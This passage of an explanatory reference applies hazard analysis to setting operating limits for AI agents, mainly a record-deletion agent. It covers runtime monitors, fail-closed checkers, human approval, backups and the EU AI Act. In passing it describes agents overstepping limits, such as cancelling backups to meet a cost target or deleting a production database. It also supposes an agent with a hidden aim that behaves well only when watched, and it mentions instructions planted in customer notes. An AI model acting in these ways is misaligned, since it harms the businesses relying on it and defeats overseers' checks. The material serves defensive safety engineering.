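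A trigger can also depend on what the agent is likely to do. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most runtime monitors look only one or a few steps ahead. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses records of earlier runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one kind of situation to another. While the agent runs, the software calculates the probability that it will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and the software can call it back before the ten minutes are up.

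In driving simulations, the software gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that caused no false alarms, but a company would need to know the shortest warning time to set a trigger. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks. Halting the agent at the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it completed fewer tasks. These methods rely on estimates of what an agent will probably do, so they suit only losses that the company can put right.

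### Finding the boundary by simulation

The subtraction works for deletions because engineers already know how many is too many. For other hazards, they may have to find the limit by experiment. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) did this for a car's automatic emergency brakes. They used STPA to find scenarios that could lead to a collision, then introduced the corresponding faults into a computer model of the car to see when the car became unsafe and which monitors detected the problem first.

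In one simulated scenario, the brake controller applied the brakes but didn't report this to the speed controller, which kept accelerating. The gap to the obstacle shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor at the brake controller detected the mismatch well before that. Monitors at the speed controller and on the network between the two controllers did not, because the speed controller and the network were working correctly. In a second scenario, an attacker flooded the network with messages to delay the sensor data, and the network monitor raised the alarm much earlier than the one at the brake controller.

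The study covered only two scenarios in a simplified model, but it shows why a single monitor may not be enough. The deletion company could run a similar experiment on a copy of its database, delaying the log by one second, then two, and so on, until the agent passed 1,000 deletions before the monitor stopped it. If this happened at a shorter delay than the calculation predicted, there would be another delay that nobody had counted.

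### A safety supervisor for warehouse robots

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to robots that carry goods in a warehouse where people also work. Negri, who works at Amazon Robotics, presented the design at an MIT workshop in March 2026. In the original design, a robot either ran normally or made an emergency stop. The proposal adds a supervisor program that watches for failing sensors and unfamiliar conditions, predicts what will happen next, and can slow the robot before a stop becomes necessary. For example, if the robot's perception gets worse, the supervisor must slow it to 0.5 metres a second within two seconds.

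When a person is within braking distance, the robot must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. At its top speed of 2 metres a second, it travels 20 centimetres in 100 milliseconds and 30 centimetres in 150 milliseconds before it begins to brake. In one of Negri's scenarios, every component meets its specification, but with 15 people and 8 robots nearby the delays add up to 116 milliseconds.

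In another scenario, a warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. The robots' operating conditions allow up to 40 in a zone, but none of the eight safety requirements ties that number to the delay. Running software agents in parallel could also increase the delay. Ten agents delete ten times as fast as one, and they may slow down the log that the monitor reads, so the company has to measure the delay with all ten running.

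The stop command can also get lost. In Negri's analysis, radio interference blocks an emergency stop, and neither the robot nor the sender detects the failure. Negri proposes that the robot acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and that the supervisor resend the command up to three times if it doesn't. The deletion company likewise needs confirmation from the database that the agent's session has closed.

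All this was a proposal with targets, and trials with real robots had not yet been scheduled. Even meeting the targets would leave some risk, because detecting 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios would mean missing 1,000.

### Choosing a safe state

One of Negri's hazards is a robot that is unable to move, and one of the unsafe control actions is stopping for too long when nobody is there. So a stop isn't automatically safe. When the deletion agent breaches a limit, the company has four main responses, and none of them works in every case:

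| Response | What happens | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent issues no new commands | Commands already in the queue still run |
| Reduce permissions | The database cancels the right to delete and leaves the right to read | The agent can't finish records it has half merged |
| Undo | Staff restore the deleted records | Restoring 1,000 takes a working day, and nobody can unsend an email |
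| Hand over | The person on call takes control, with a list of unfinished work | This may take 15 minutes, and the person needs to understand the list |

Reducing permissions is often the best first step because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction to pause. The other responses can follow once the agent can do no more damage.

Stopping an agent is most dangerous when it is halfway through a change. Suppose the agent is moving 40,000 customer records to a new database in batches, deleting the originals after copying each batch. If a monitor stops it after 24,000 records, those records are only in the new database and the other 16,000 are only in the old one. Whichever database the website uses, thousands of customers have no service until someone finishes or reverses the move.

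The company can avoid this by planning a different order of work before the move begins. The agent first copies everything and leaves the originals alone. A separate program then compares the two databases and copies across any orders that arrived in the meantime. Someone switches the website to the new database, and the company deletes the old one a week later. If the agent stops at any point before the switch, the system is in a safe state because the website still uses the old database, which is complete.

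If the company can't rearrange the work in this way, it may be better to let the agent finish the current batch before stopping, depending on why it has to stop. An agent approaching a spending limit can probably finish the batch. But if the agent is following instructions that an outsider planted in a customer's notes, the company can't rely on it to finish anything, and an ordinary program should complete or reverse the batch instead.

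### Testing safeguards during a run

The company tests the policy checker before each run, but the checker could fail a minute later. To find out, the company has to repeat the test with a forbidden deletion of a dummy record. The time between tests then counts as part of the delay. At the original rate of 20 deletions a minute, with a test every ten minutes and a person who needs up to 15 minutes to stop the agent, the worst case is

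20 × (10 + 15) = 500 unchecked deletions.

With a test every hour it would be 1,500, more than staff can repair in a day. Even if the agent had deleted nothing before the checker failed, the company would have to test at least every 35 minutes. Both figures assume that something other than the checker enforces the cap of 20 a minute, since otherwise the cap would fail along with the checker.

Testing isn't enough for permanent losses, because a single unchecked deletion could destroy a record that nobody can restore. To prevent such losses, the checker has to *fail closed*, meaning that no command gets through if the checker breaks. Research systems often do the opposite. Reddy and colleagues' gates let a command through if the gate itself crashed, to avoid blocking good commands. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the software accepted the agent's latest proposal after three failed attempts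 so that the episode could continue. Both choices make sense in an experiment but would be dangerous with a live database.

Someone should also review the commands the checker has blocked. The airline's baggage gate was nearly always wrong, but a test with a forbidden command would not have revealed this, because it was rejecting permitted commands.

### What people can usefully confirm

Having a person approve every action would be too slow for the deletion agent, which proposes 20 deletions a minute and so leaves three seconds to review each. At ten seconds each, approving 1,000 deletions would take nearly three hours, longer than the agent's two-hour run. Doshi and colleagues also warn that people who see too many requests get used to them and stop paying attention, though they don't measure how quickly this happens. They would ask for approval only when a decision could lead to an actual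 loss.

For the deletion company, this could mean that the agent asks a person only about pairs of records with the same name but different birth dates, such as the two Ana Costas. The person should see the database records themselves, because a summary by the agent would repeat any mistake the agent had made. If nobody answers, the agent should leave both records alone and move on to the next pair.

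The permission request also has to be about the action that could cause harm. In the calendar example, the agent asked whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agreed, but the agent never showed the user the email that mentioned the medical appointment.

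## Does this kind of analysis find the right limits, and can it work for general-purpose agents?

People who use STPA seem to find more safety requirements than people who use older methods, but nobody has measured whether the limits they derive prevent accidents with AI agents. The studies so far count requirements, scenarios or past incidents, and none tests whether a particular limit, such as the deletion company's 1,000, is right.

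### Experiments and pilots

The most controlled comparison is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart analysed the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Each of three groups of seven used STPA on one system, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) on another and fault trees on the third, with two hours of training and two hours of work each time.

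| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

"All requirements" means everything the students found with any of the three methods, so it excludes requirements that everybody missed. The first column adds up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement twice if two methods found it, or that the lists never overlapped. Either way, 44% is STPA's share of what the three methods produced, not the share of the true requirements that STPA users found.

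With STPA, the students took about 23% longer than with FMEA and produced about 36% more requirements. They also came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with extra time. The differences in output were statistically significant, but they come from nine group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner develop software for STPA, which gives them a stake in the result.

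*An STPA Primer* goes further, claiming that the causes analysts identify with STPA are a "superset" of those they identify with other techniques. The experiment contradicts that, at least for beginners, because the students using STPA missed 30% of the types of requirement that the three methods produced between them. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a case study by Leveson and colleagues on an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA exposed hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. A single case analysed by STPA's inventor can't show how large the advantage usually is, though the omitted hazards matter whoever found them. The *Primer* also makes the fair point that few of the older methods have been scientifically evaluated.

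Most of the industry evidence comes from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of a pilot on service reliability, in which two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects. The analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done it at the outset. This judgement was made in hindsight, and there was no comparison to show how many of the defects an ordinary design review would have caught.

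Later analyses seem to have taken less work. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) report in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that each took engineer-weeks and that together they found hundreds of scenarios, which Google could address before they caused an outage. Some of those scenarios might never have caused one. Klein writes in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that his team at Google has "prevented major incidents", but the abstract gives no figures.

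These results make STPA a reasonable choice for finding requirements in complicated software. But they don't cover AI agents or measure how many accidents an agent's operating envelope prevented.

### Language models as analysts

STPA produces a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. A company that changes its agent's tools every month could hardly redo the analysis by hand each time, so several groups have tried using language models to do it.

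Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the losses, hazards and control diagram for the STPA handbook's aircraft brake example, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. They rated 49 of the scenarios as correct and useful.

The second result is hard to accept because 22 of the 50 scenarios were about unrelated systems. The prompt had included hazards from those systems, which the handbook uses as examples. One scenario describes a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The annotators rated all 22 as correct and useful, although the researchers had defined a scenario as incorrect if it didn't concern the system or its environment. If those 22 are counted as incorrect, the score falls from 98% to 54%, which is close to the results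 of earlier studies, in which about half of the output or less was correct. The handbook may also have been in the model's training data. Nobody measured what the model had missed, although omissions matter more for safety than a few useless entries.

The model did better at checking links between losses and hazards. It found every link in the handbook and at least one that had apparently been overlooked, between unnecessary radiation exposure and physical injury to someone who isn't a patient.

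Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which ordinary software controls the structure of the analysis. For each command the model lists, the software creates four slots, one for each form of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why that form doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a form, but the model can still leave out a controller or a command, and the software then creates no slots for the missing commands.

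The researchers then applied STPA to the tool itself. One hazard was that somebody might change the model between two analyses without recording it. They derived eight principles for governing such tools, including logging every call to the model, and 21 for writing a good analysis. To see whether models would arrive at the same principles, they had the tool analyse its own description. Between them, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced text matching all eight governance principles and 18 of the 21 writing principles. GPT-4o and its smaller version matched three governance principles and 12 writing principles.

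A keyword-search program did the matching, so the scores partly reflect how much the models wrote. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, the weaker pair went from covering three governance principles to covering all eight. An early run had suggested that the pair covered all eight only when its prompt included the full set of principles. The researchers report that this result disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings. A language model used as a second judge agreed only moderately with the keyword program, and no safety engineer independently scored the analyses.

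The most useful finding for a company is how much the models differed. On the same three hardware systems, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer list could be more thorough or just more padded, and nobody can tell which without a human baseline. In one case, eight of a model's answers were cut off, and the software recorded them as "not applicable". The software logged this, but someone who read only the table could mistake a failed answer for a judgement that a command was harmless.

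So a company can sensibly use a model to suggest additions to a list people have written and to look for missing links, but it has no good evidence for letting a model decide that the list is finished.

### Completeness

Human analysts can't show that their list is complete either. The presentation *STPA for Program Management* (2025) reports that three people spent about 50 hours in meetings analysing a training programme on generative AI, and it describes the result as accurate but "not exhaustive". That is a safer description of any such analysis than Klein's (2025), which calls the output of STPA a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

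A company can at least estimate how much it has missed. Suppose two teams analyse the deletion agent separately. One finds 30 loss scenarios, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 60% of the first team's scenarios. If it would find any scenario with the same probability, its 24 are 60% of a total of

24 ÷ 0.6 = 40.

The teams have found 36 between them, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But two teams with similar training will tend to miss the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

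A better reply to the objection is that many limits don't require a complete list of causes. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that a system can be in a hazardous state for a long time before an accident, which gives engineers more opportunity to prevent the accident than any single failure would. For example, a tested backup that the agent can't reach protects against deletion by any route, including routes nobody thought of. This works only if the analysts have identified the hazard. If nobody at the company had thought of private details reaching the wrong person, the company would have no limit on emails.

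### Dependence on the analyst

Google describes STPA as a "paper and pencil method", and two analysts using it may reach different conclusions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis* argues that expert judgement may be the best available basis when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. That is a good defence of using judgement, but it gives a company no reason to trust one team's judgement over another's.

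The written trace from losses to limits is a stronger defence. Suppose one team limits the agent to 1,000 deletions between backups and another allows 2,000. The trace shows that the first team assumed staff could restore 125 records an hour and the second assumed 250. The company can settle this by timing the staff. If the teams disagree about what counts as a loss, measuring won't resolve it, but the managers can see that the decision is theirs.

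### Probabilities

Unlike STPA, probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a loss is. The nuclear industry uses it alongside its other analyses. An analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong and multiplies this by the probability that each safeguard fails.

Suppose the deletion agent makes a mass deletion by mistake twice a year, and the latest backup turns out to be unusable 5% of the time (both figures are invented). The company should then expect

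2 × 0.05 = 0.1 permanent losses a year,

or one every ten years. A more careful agent that made half as many mistakes would reduce this to one in 20 years. If testing each backup cut the 5% to 0.5%, the figure would be one in 100 years. A company that can afford only one improvement would learn from this which one to buy. An STPA table would list both problems without ranking them.

*An STPA Primer* objects that such arithmetic assumes chains of random, independent failures, which is a better assumption for relays than for software or people. The calculation also gives no weight to scenarios the analyst left out, so both methods have the completeness problem, and a precise-looking answer can hide it.

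Probabilistic risk assessment is still useful. It gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission the reason for its fourth criterion for operating limits, and good risk analysts model shared causes explicitly. *Evaluation comments from professionals*, a page of testimonials from John Thomas's School for a course by one of STPA's authors, includes a student's view that STPA could be a useful complement to probabilistic risk assessment. Everyone from the Commission who took the course's closing survey agreed that STPA gives insights beyond their current processes. The opinions of satisfied students are weak evidence, but it makes sense for the company to use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate probabilities where it has data.

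The company will have data mainly on agents' frequent, minor mistakes, because a few thousand runs are enough to count those, and almost none on rare permanent losses. Probabilities can therefore help the company decide which safeguard to improve first, but an estimate of one loss in 100 years is a poor reason to let an agent run without a backup.

### Worst cases and small envelopes

The company assumed that every deletion might be wrong, so a job of about 42 hours took 50 days. An operator could reasonably object that a method that causes such delays will lead people to ignore the limits or do without the agent.

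The best reply is that the company can often change the system to make the worst case less bad. For example, the agent could mark records as deleted instead of removing them. The website and the email program would ignore marked records, and a separate program would remove them after seven days. If the marks were wrong, a program could reverse thousands of them within minutes without touching newer orders. The limit would no longer depend on how fast staff can restore records, and the agent could mark all 50,000 duplicates in one job, provided somebody checked them within the week.

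No such change makes a sent email reversible, so the envelope for emails stays small.

### An agent with no fixed task

So far the company has known what its agent is for. Suppose it now installs a general-purpose agent that can use a browser, run programs, manage cloud storage and send email. A manager asks the agent to cut the $9,000 monthly storage bill by a third.

The agent could save $500 by deleting old logs, $1,800 by compressing images and scanned documents, and $700 by removing forgotten test copies. Together these save $3,000, exactly a third. The backup service also costs $3,000 a month, so cancelling it would meet the target in one step. The agent needn't be malicious or confused to do this, since nobody mentioned the backups. An analyst who had studied the deletion of duplicate customer records would have had no reason to consider a billing page.

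Analysts can list an agent's commands, and the contexts in which each is dangerous, only when the agent has a fixed task. Without one, a more capable agent may also find more ways to act that they didn't foresee. Analysts can respond in three main ways.

**The company could restrict the agent to narrow tasks** by giving it access to a single folder and permission to delete logs more than 90 days old. Analysts can study this thoroughly, and the agent can't reach the backups. But the agent can save only $500, so an employee will have to do the rest or will be tempted to use an agent that nobody has analysed. The restriction also has to be in the agent's credentials, not just in its instructions. Even the narrow task can go wrong, for instance if the company needs one of the deleted logs as evidence in a dispute.

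The company could write **a separate envelope for each use**, such as cleaning up storage or writing to suppliers, and give each envelope its own credentials. Khlaaf's taxonomy of domains and the rules for the calendar agent both fit this approach. The storage envelope might permit the agent to delete logs and test copies, compress files and change storage settings, which is enough to save the full $3,000. It would exclude the billing page. But how long the company keeps its backups is also a storage setting. If the analysts overlooked this, the agent could shorten the period from 30 days to one, and the company might lose the only copies of records it hadn't yet noticed were missing.

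Analyzing 12 uses at 50 hours each would take 600 hours, although *Systematic Hazard Analysis* predicts that analysts could reuse much of one analysis in the next. Some of the 66 possible pairs of uses will also interact. For example, the agent might save a customer list to a shared folder during one job and attach it to an email to a supplier during another. A person or program has to decide which envelope applies to each request, and requests that fit none have to wait.

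Whatever the task, the company can **limit the agent's effects** instead of listing permitted methods. It limits the agent's *reach* (what it can affect), its *rate* (how much it can change in a given time) and the *reversibility* of what it does. For example, the agent may not touch backups or other safeguards, may change at most 5% of the stored files a day, and may replace or delete a file only if the old version remains recoverable for seven days. The agent can then save $3,000 by any combination of methods that obeys these rules, including ones nobody anticipated, but it can't cancel the backup service or shorten the retention period.

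The weakness is effects that nobody notices in time to undo them. For example, the agent might compress scanned contracts so heavily that the small print is illegible. The originals can be recovered for a week, but nobody opens a contract until the following month.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a similar incident at Google in 2021. A program reduced the computing resources reserved for services that weren't using their full share. It received a figure that was too low for one critical service and scheduled a large cut. Google's system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone, and the cut took effect and caused a significant outage. A delay lets people reverse an action only if they receive the information they need to do so.

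| Answer | Saving it permits | Harm it prevents | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | $500 | Cancelled backups, shorter retention, illegible scans | Deletion of a log needed as evidence |
| One envelope per use | $3,000 | Cancelled backups | Shorter retention, because nobody listed it |
| Bounded effects | $3,000 | Cancelled backups, shorter retention | Illegible scans that nobody checks within a week |

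Bounding effects still requires a hazard analysis, because otherwise the company wouldn't know that the retention period was a safeguard. The analysts need to list the losses, the safeguards and every way the agent can affect something outside its workspace. That list is usually shorter than a list of things the agent might do, and testers can attack it directly. But it can also be incomplete, as the name lookups at OpenAI showed. An agent can also act through people. For example, an agent without access to the billing page could ask an employee to cancel the backup service.

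An agent might also pursue an aim that its operators don't know about, and behave well whenever it expects somebody to check. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence about later runs. Limits on effects handle this better than a list of approved tasks in the agent's instructions, because they don't depend on the agent's intentions, as long as the agent can't alter the software that enforces them. It could still do harm slowly while obeying each limit. An agent allowed to change 5% of the files each day could change all of them in 20 days, so the company also needs a monthly limit.

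The three answers work best together. The company can limit the effects of everything the agent does, and add an envelope for a particular use where the harm depends on content, such as email. It can allow irreversible actions only in narrow tasks that analysts have studied.

This arrangement fails for an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can write to anyone on any subject. Limiting how often it sends messages doesn't help much, because a single message can leak a customer's medical history and nobody can recall it. Analysts also can't describe every acceptable message in advance. Under the strict definition, such an agent's envelope is empty. The company has to remove one of those three abilities, have a person read each message before it goes out, or openly accept that the agent may leak something.

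## Who sets the limits, and what reopens them?

The company that runs an agent has to set most of the agent's limits, because nobody else knows the agent's surroundings well enough. But the company depends on the model's developer and the makers of the agent's tools for facts it can't find out alone, and a change by either can suddenly make a limit wrong.

### Who knows what

The developer of the model behind the deletion agent knows how the model behaved in tests and when the next version is due. The database provider knows what each command does and how long a deletion stays reversible. The company knows who is on call, how fast its staff can repair records and what other programs use the database. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway knew that deletions through its API took effect immediately. Only PocketOS could know that an agent was working on a machine with a token on it, and apparently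 nobody connected the two facts.

For the deletion agent, the analysis would need at least the following exchange (the list is this reference's own):

- The model's developer tells the company which version it is supplying, announces changes before making them, and describes the tests behind each rating, including the harness and any known misbehaviour.
- The database provider explains what each credential permits, which actions people can undo through each interface and for how long, and what happens to queued commands after a stop.
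- The company tells both of them what the agent is for, which of their safeguards it relies on, and what has nearly gone wrong.

The company's part is easy to forget. If the database provider doesn't know that a customer relies on a 48-hour delay before deletions, the provider may shorten the delay to save storage.

This exchange gets harder when other organisations' agents are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs all of them. If a vendor runs the model, the vendor and the organisation jointly deploy one agent, but the organisation keeps authority over the system. Under "federated governance", several organisations' agents work together under agreed rules. In "open environments", agents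 deal with strangers' agents under no common authority.

A company can leave singular governance without changing anything itself. If a customer uses an AI agent to answer the deletion agent's emails, the system now includes an agent that the company doesn't govern, and the company may not notice.

Suppose a delivery firm's agent also reads the customer records and redirects parcels when an address changes. If the deletion agent wrongly merges two customers' records, the company can restore both from its backup, but it can't recall a parcel that has gone to the wrong house. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can't reverse such an action alone and must rely on cooperation, contracts or the law, all of which are slow. The two firms could agree that the delivery agent waits a day before acting on a merged record. They would also have to agree on what the record's fields mean,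 since a field such as "authorised" may mean different things to each firm.

When agents work across organisations, nobody sees the whole system, because each organisation's logs and monitoring normally stop at its own boundary. Each organisation then has to treat the others' agents as part of its system's environment. It can assume the worst about them, or assume that they follow the agreed rules and record that assumption.

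### What developers' thresholds settle

Developers set some limits themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for capabilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. The framework's 2025 version covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic similarly introduced its bioweapon filters because it couldn't rule out that a new model had reached a threshold in the policy in force at the time.

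Developers use such thresholds to help decide whether to release a model, how to protect it from theft, which requests to block and who may use a version with fewer filters. It makes sense to decide these things for the whole model, because no customer can stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon.

Capability thresholds leave nearly all of the deletion agent's operating limits undecided. The PocketOS deletion required a stray token but no unusual hacking skill, so a model well below the High threshold could do the same. No threshold covers the age of a customer's backup either.

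A threshold can affect what the company assumes about its safeguards. If the developer reports that a model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, the company has less reason to assume that its sandbox will contain the model. A model below the High threshold can still get round a badly configured checker, so a lower rating doesn't show that the safeguards will work. *System cards*, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests, are often more useful to the company than the level, since they may describe conduct such as going beyond the scope of a task, but they can't include tests with the company's own tools and credentials.

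### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, who develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or perform a safety function in certain regulated products. Merging customer records is probably not high-risk. Suppose instead that the company buys an agent that screens job applications and deletes the ones it rejects.

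Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the provider's duties after the changes of July 2026. The provider must define an *intended purpose*, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider must also identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and reduce them until the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable. These duties include considering foreseeable misuse, which can result from interaction with other AI systems.

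The provider then has to write instructions for use that cover the system's tested accuracy, circumstances that could make it dangerous, the maintenance it needs and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to stop it "in a safe state".

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the company to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk.

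A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Whoever makes one to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An upgrade the provider planned and assessed in advance doesn't count. Cancelling the company's backup service probably doesn't count either, because the backup is arguably not part of the AI system. The cancellation would still reopen a hazard analysis immediately.

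The Act therefore requires only parts of an operating envelope. The intended purpose corresponds to the entry for task and domain, and the oversight measures partly cover the entries for people and the response to a breach. But the provider writes the instructions without knowing what backups or staff a particular customer has, and it has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information. None of these articles requires anyone to check a list of conditions before each run or to derive limits from how the whole system could fail.

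A conscientious provider could get closer to an envelope within the existing rules. The Act lets it identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, so it could write "do not run without a restore-tested backup" into the instructions, and the deployer would have to follow them. Article 25 also requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty is the nearest legal counterpart to the exchange described earlier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds breaches of it to the offences that can lead to fines.

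The 2026 regulation also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For most systems already in use by then, they apply only after "significant changes in their designs". Operators of older systems will therefore have a reason to describe a change as minor, even though someone should be checking how it affects the limits.

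Standards specifically for agents are at an earlier stage. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described plans in February 2026 for voluntary guidelines, protocols that let agents work together, and research on how agents prove their identity. NIST was then still collecting comments on security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such frameworks aren't binding but often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing requirements. Better identity standards would help the deletion company check which credentials its agent holds, but they wouldn't specify what state the backup must be in.

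### Changes that should reopen the analysis

If every small change reopened the whole analysis, the company would never finish it, and staff would stop reporting changes. Like a chemical plant, it needs a procedure for deciding which ones matter. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extend STPA to systems that alter their own configuration, and sort the alterations by their effect on safety. The same idea works for changes that people make to the deletion agent:

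- A new layout for the nightly report affects no safety function, so it needs no analysis.
- Lowering the rate from 20 deletions a minute to 10 is safe in any conditions the company has analysed, so staff may do it at any time.
- Raising the rate to 40 is safe only if the alarm moves to 400 deletions and the person on call can stop the agent within 15 minutes. Software can check both before making the change.
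- Nobody has analysed a new tool in advance, so the agent shouldn't use it until somebody has.

For changes like the last one, Diemert and Weber describe systems that assess the new configuration while running. The deletion company has no reliable way to automate that assessment, so people should do it before the next run. Diemert and Weber also warn that the software making the changes can cause a hazard. For example, a script might raise the rate to 40 and crash before moving the alarm.

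The following changes should reopen at least part of the analysis. The examples are invented.

| Change | What to examine again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Rates, delays and every test that used the old model | The checker's miss rate came from commands that the old model wrote |
| New tool | Its unsafe control actions, alone and combined with existing tools | A refund tool could pay the wrong Ana Costa |
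| New data source | Who can write to it and where its contents may go | A complaints form lets strangers write text that the agent reads |
| New credential | Everything the agent can now reach | A token for sending email also opens the backup storage |
| More agents | Shared totals and the monitor's delay | Ten agents slow down the log that the monitor reads |
| New task | Losses and hazards, from the beginning | Deleting inactive customers leaves no surviving record |
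| Near miss | Whether the analysts had listed the scenario | The agent tries to delete a backup and the checker refuses |
| Failed assumption | Every limit that relies on it | Staff restore 100 records an hour in a drill, not 125, so the limit falls to 800 |

The trace from losses to limits shows what each change affects. The slower drill affects the limit on deletions and the alarm that depends on it, but not the limit on emails. If somebody changes the agent's permissions during a run, the company should interrupt the agent, because a check at the start of the task would miss the change.

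Near misses and failed assumptions are the hardest to catch because nobody plans them. Other companies' experience is little help so far. Reid and colleagues observe that public incident databases mainly contain harms that have already become public, and that companies have reasons not to disclose failures they contained.

### A faster model with the same permissions

Suppose the developer releases a new model that works three times as fast as the old one and makes fewer mistakes. The company installs it without changing any tools, credentials or instructions. The operating envelope gives a rate of 20 deletions a minute, but that was only the old model's speed and nothing enforces it, so the new model makes 60 deletions a minute.

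The alarm at 700 deletions keeps the total within 1,000 only at the old rate. If the checker fails and the person on call takes the full 15 minutes to stop the agent, the new model can reach

700 + (60 × 15) = 1,600 deletions.

Staff would need nearly 13 hours to repair those, so customers could go without service for more than a working day. The lower error rate doesn't make the limit acceptable, because the limit is based on the assumption that any deletion might be wrong.

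A review of permissions would show no difference between the two systems, and the benchmark scores would probably have improved. To catch the problem, somebody has to time the new model on a copy of the database before approving it. The company could then move the alarm to the 100th deletion or arrange for someone to respond within five minutes. It could also have the database enforce a limit of 20 deletions a minute, which gives up the extra speed but keeps the next upgrade from invalidating the alarm in the same way. The deletion rate can also rise without a new model, for example if the supplier installs faster computers or the harness starts sending several commands at once.

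### Who can refuse

A manager with a deadline will eventually find a 50-day job too slow and ask to raise the limit from 1,000 deletions to 2,000 for one week. If nothing goes wrong, the next request will be easier to grant, because the company will seem to have evidence that 2,000 is safe. But even after 20 nights without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 14% of nights (at 95% confidence, if the nights are independent).

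Reid and colleagues explicitly leave out cases in which people break the rules they agreed to, so their framework doesn't address this kind of pressure directly. Some of their controls would help anyway. They recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent or revoke its access, since otherwise reviewers can approve actions but can't really intervene. They also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When reviews exceed that limit, the organisation slows the work down, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers.

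The deletion company could let anyone stop the agent but let only one or two people waive a condition. Those people shouldn't be waiting for the results of the run or have bonuses that depend on it. Each waiver should expire after one run. If the company keeps waiving the same condition, it should treat this as a failed assumption and reopen the analysis, because either the limit is wrong or the job doesn't fit the system. A manager who wants a permanently higher limit can pay for more staff to restore records, or have the agent mark records as deleted instead of removing them.

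People with the power to refuse may use it too often, since they get blamed for accidents but not for delays. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond experiments because risk assessors won't approve behaviour that they can't characterise. One option they raise is to approve the agent's plans instead of the agent. Another is to build up evidence over time, as an employer does with an apprentice, though they acknowledge that nobody can hold an AI answerable for its actions. The comparison is also weak because a supplier can replace a model overnight and make much of the evidence out of date.

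Such evidence is also of little use for permanent losses. Anyone who refuses should at least have to say which limit applies and what measurement would change the decision, so that the manager can get that measurement.

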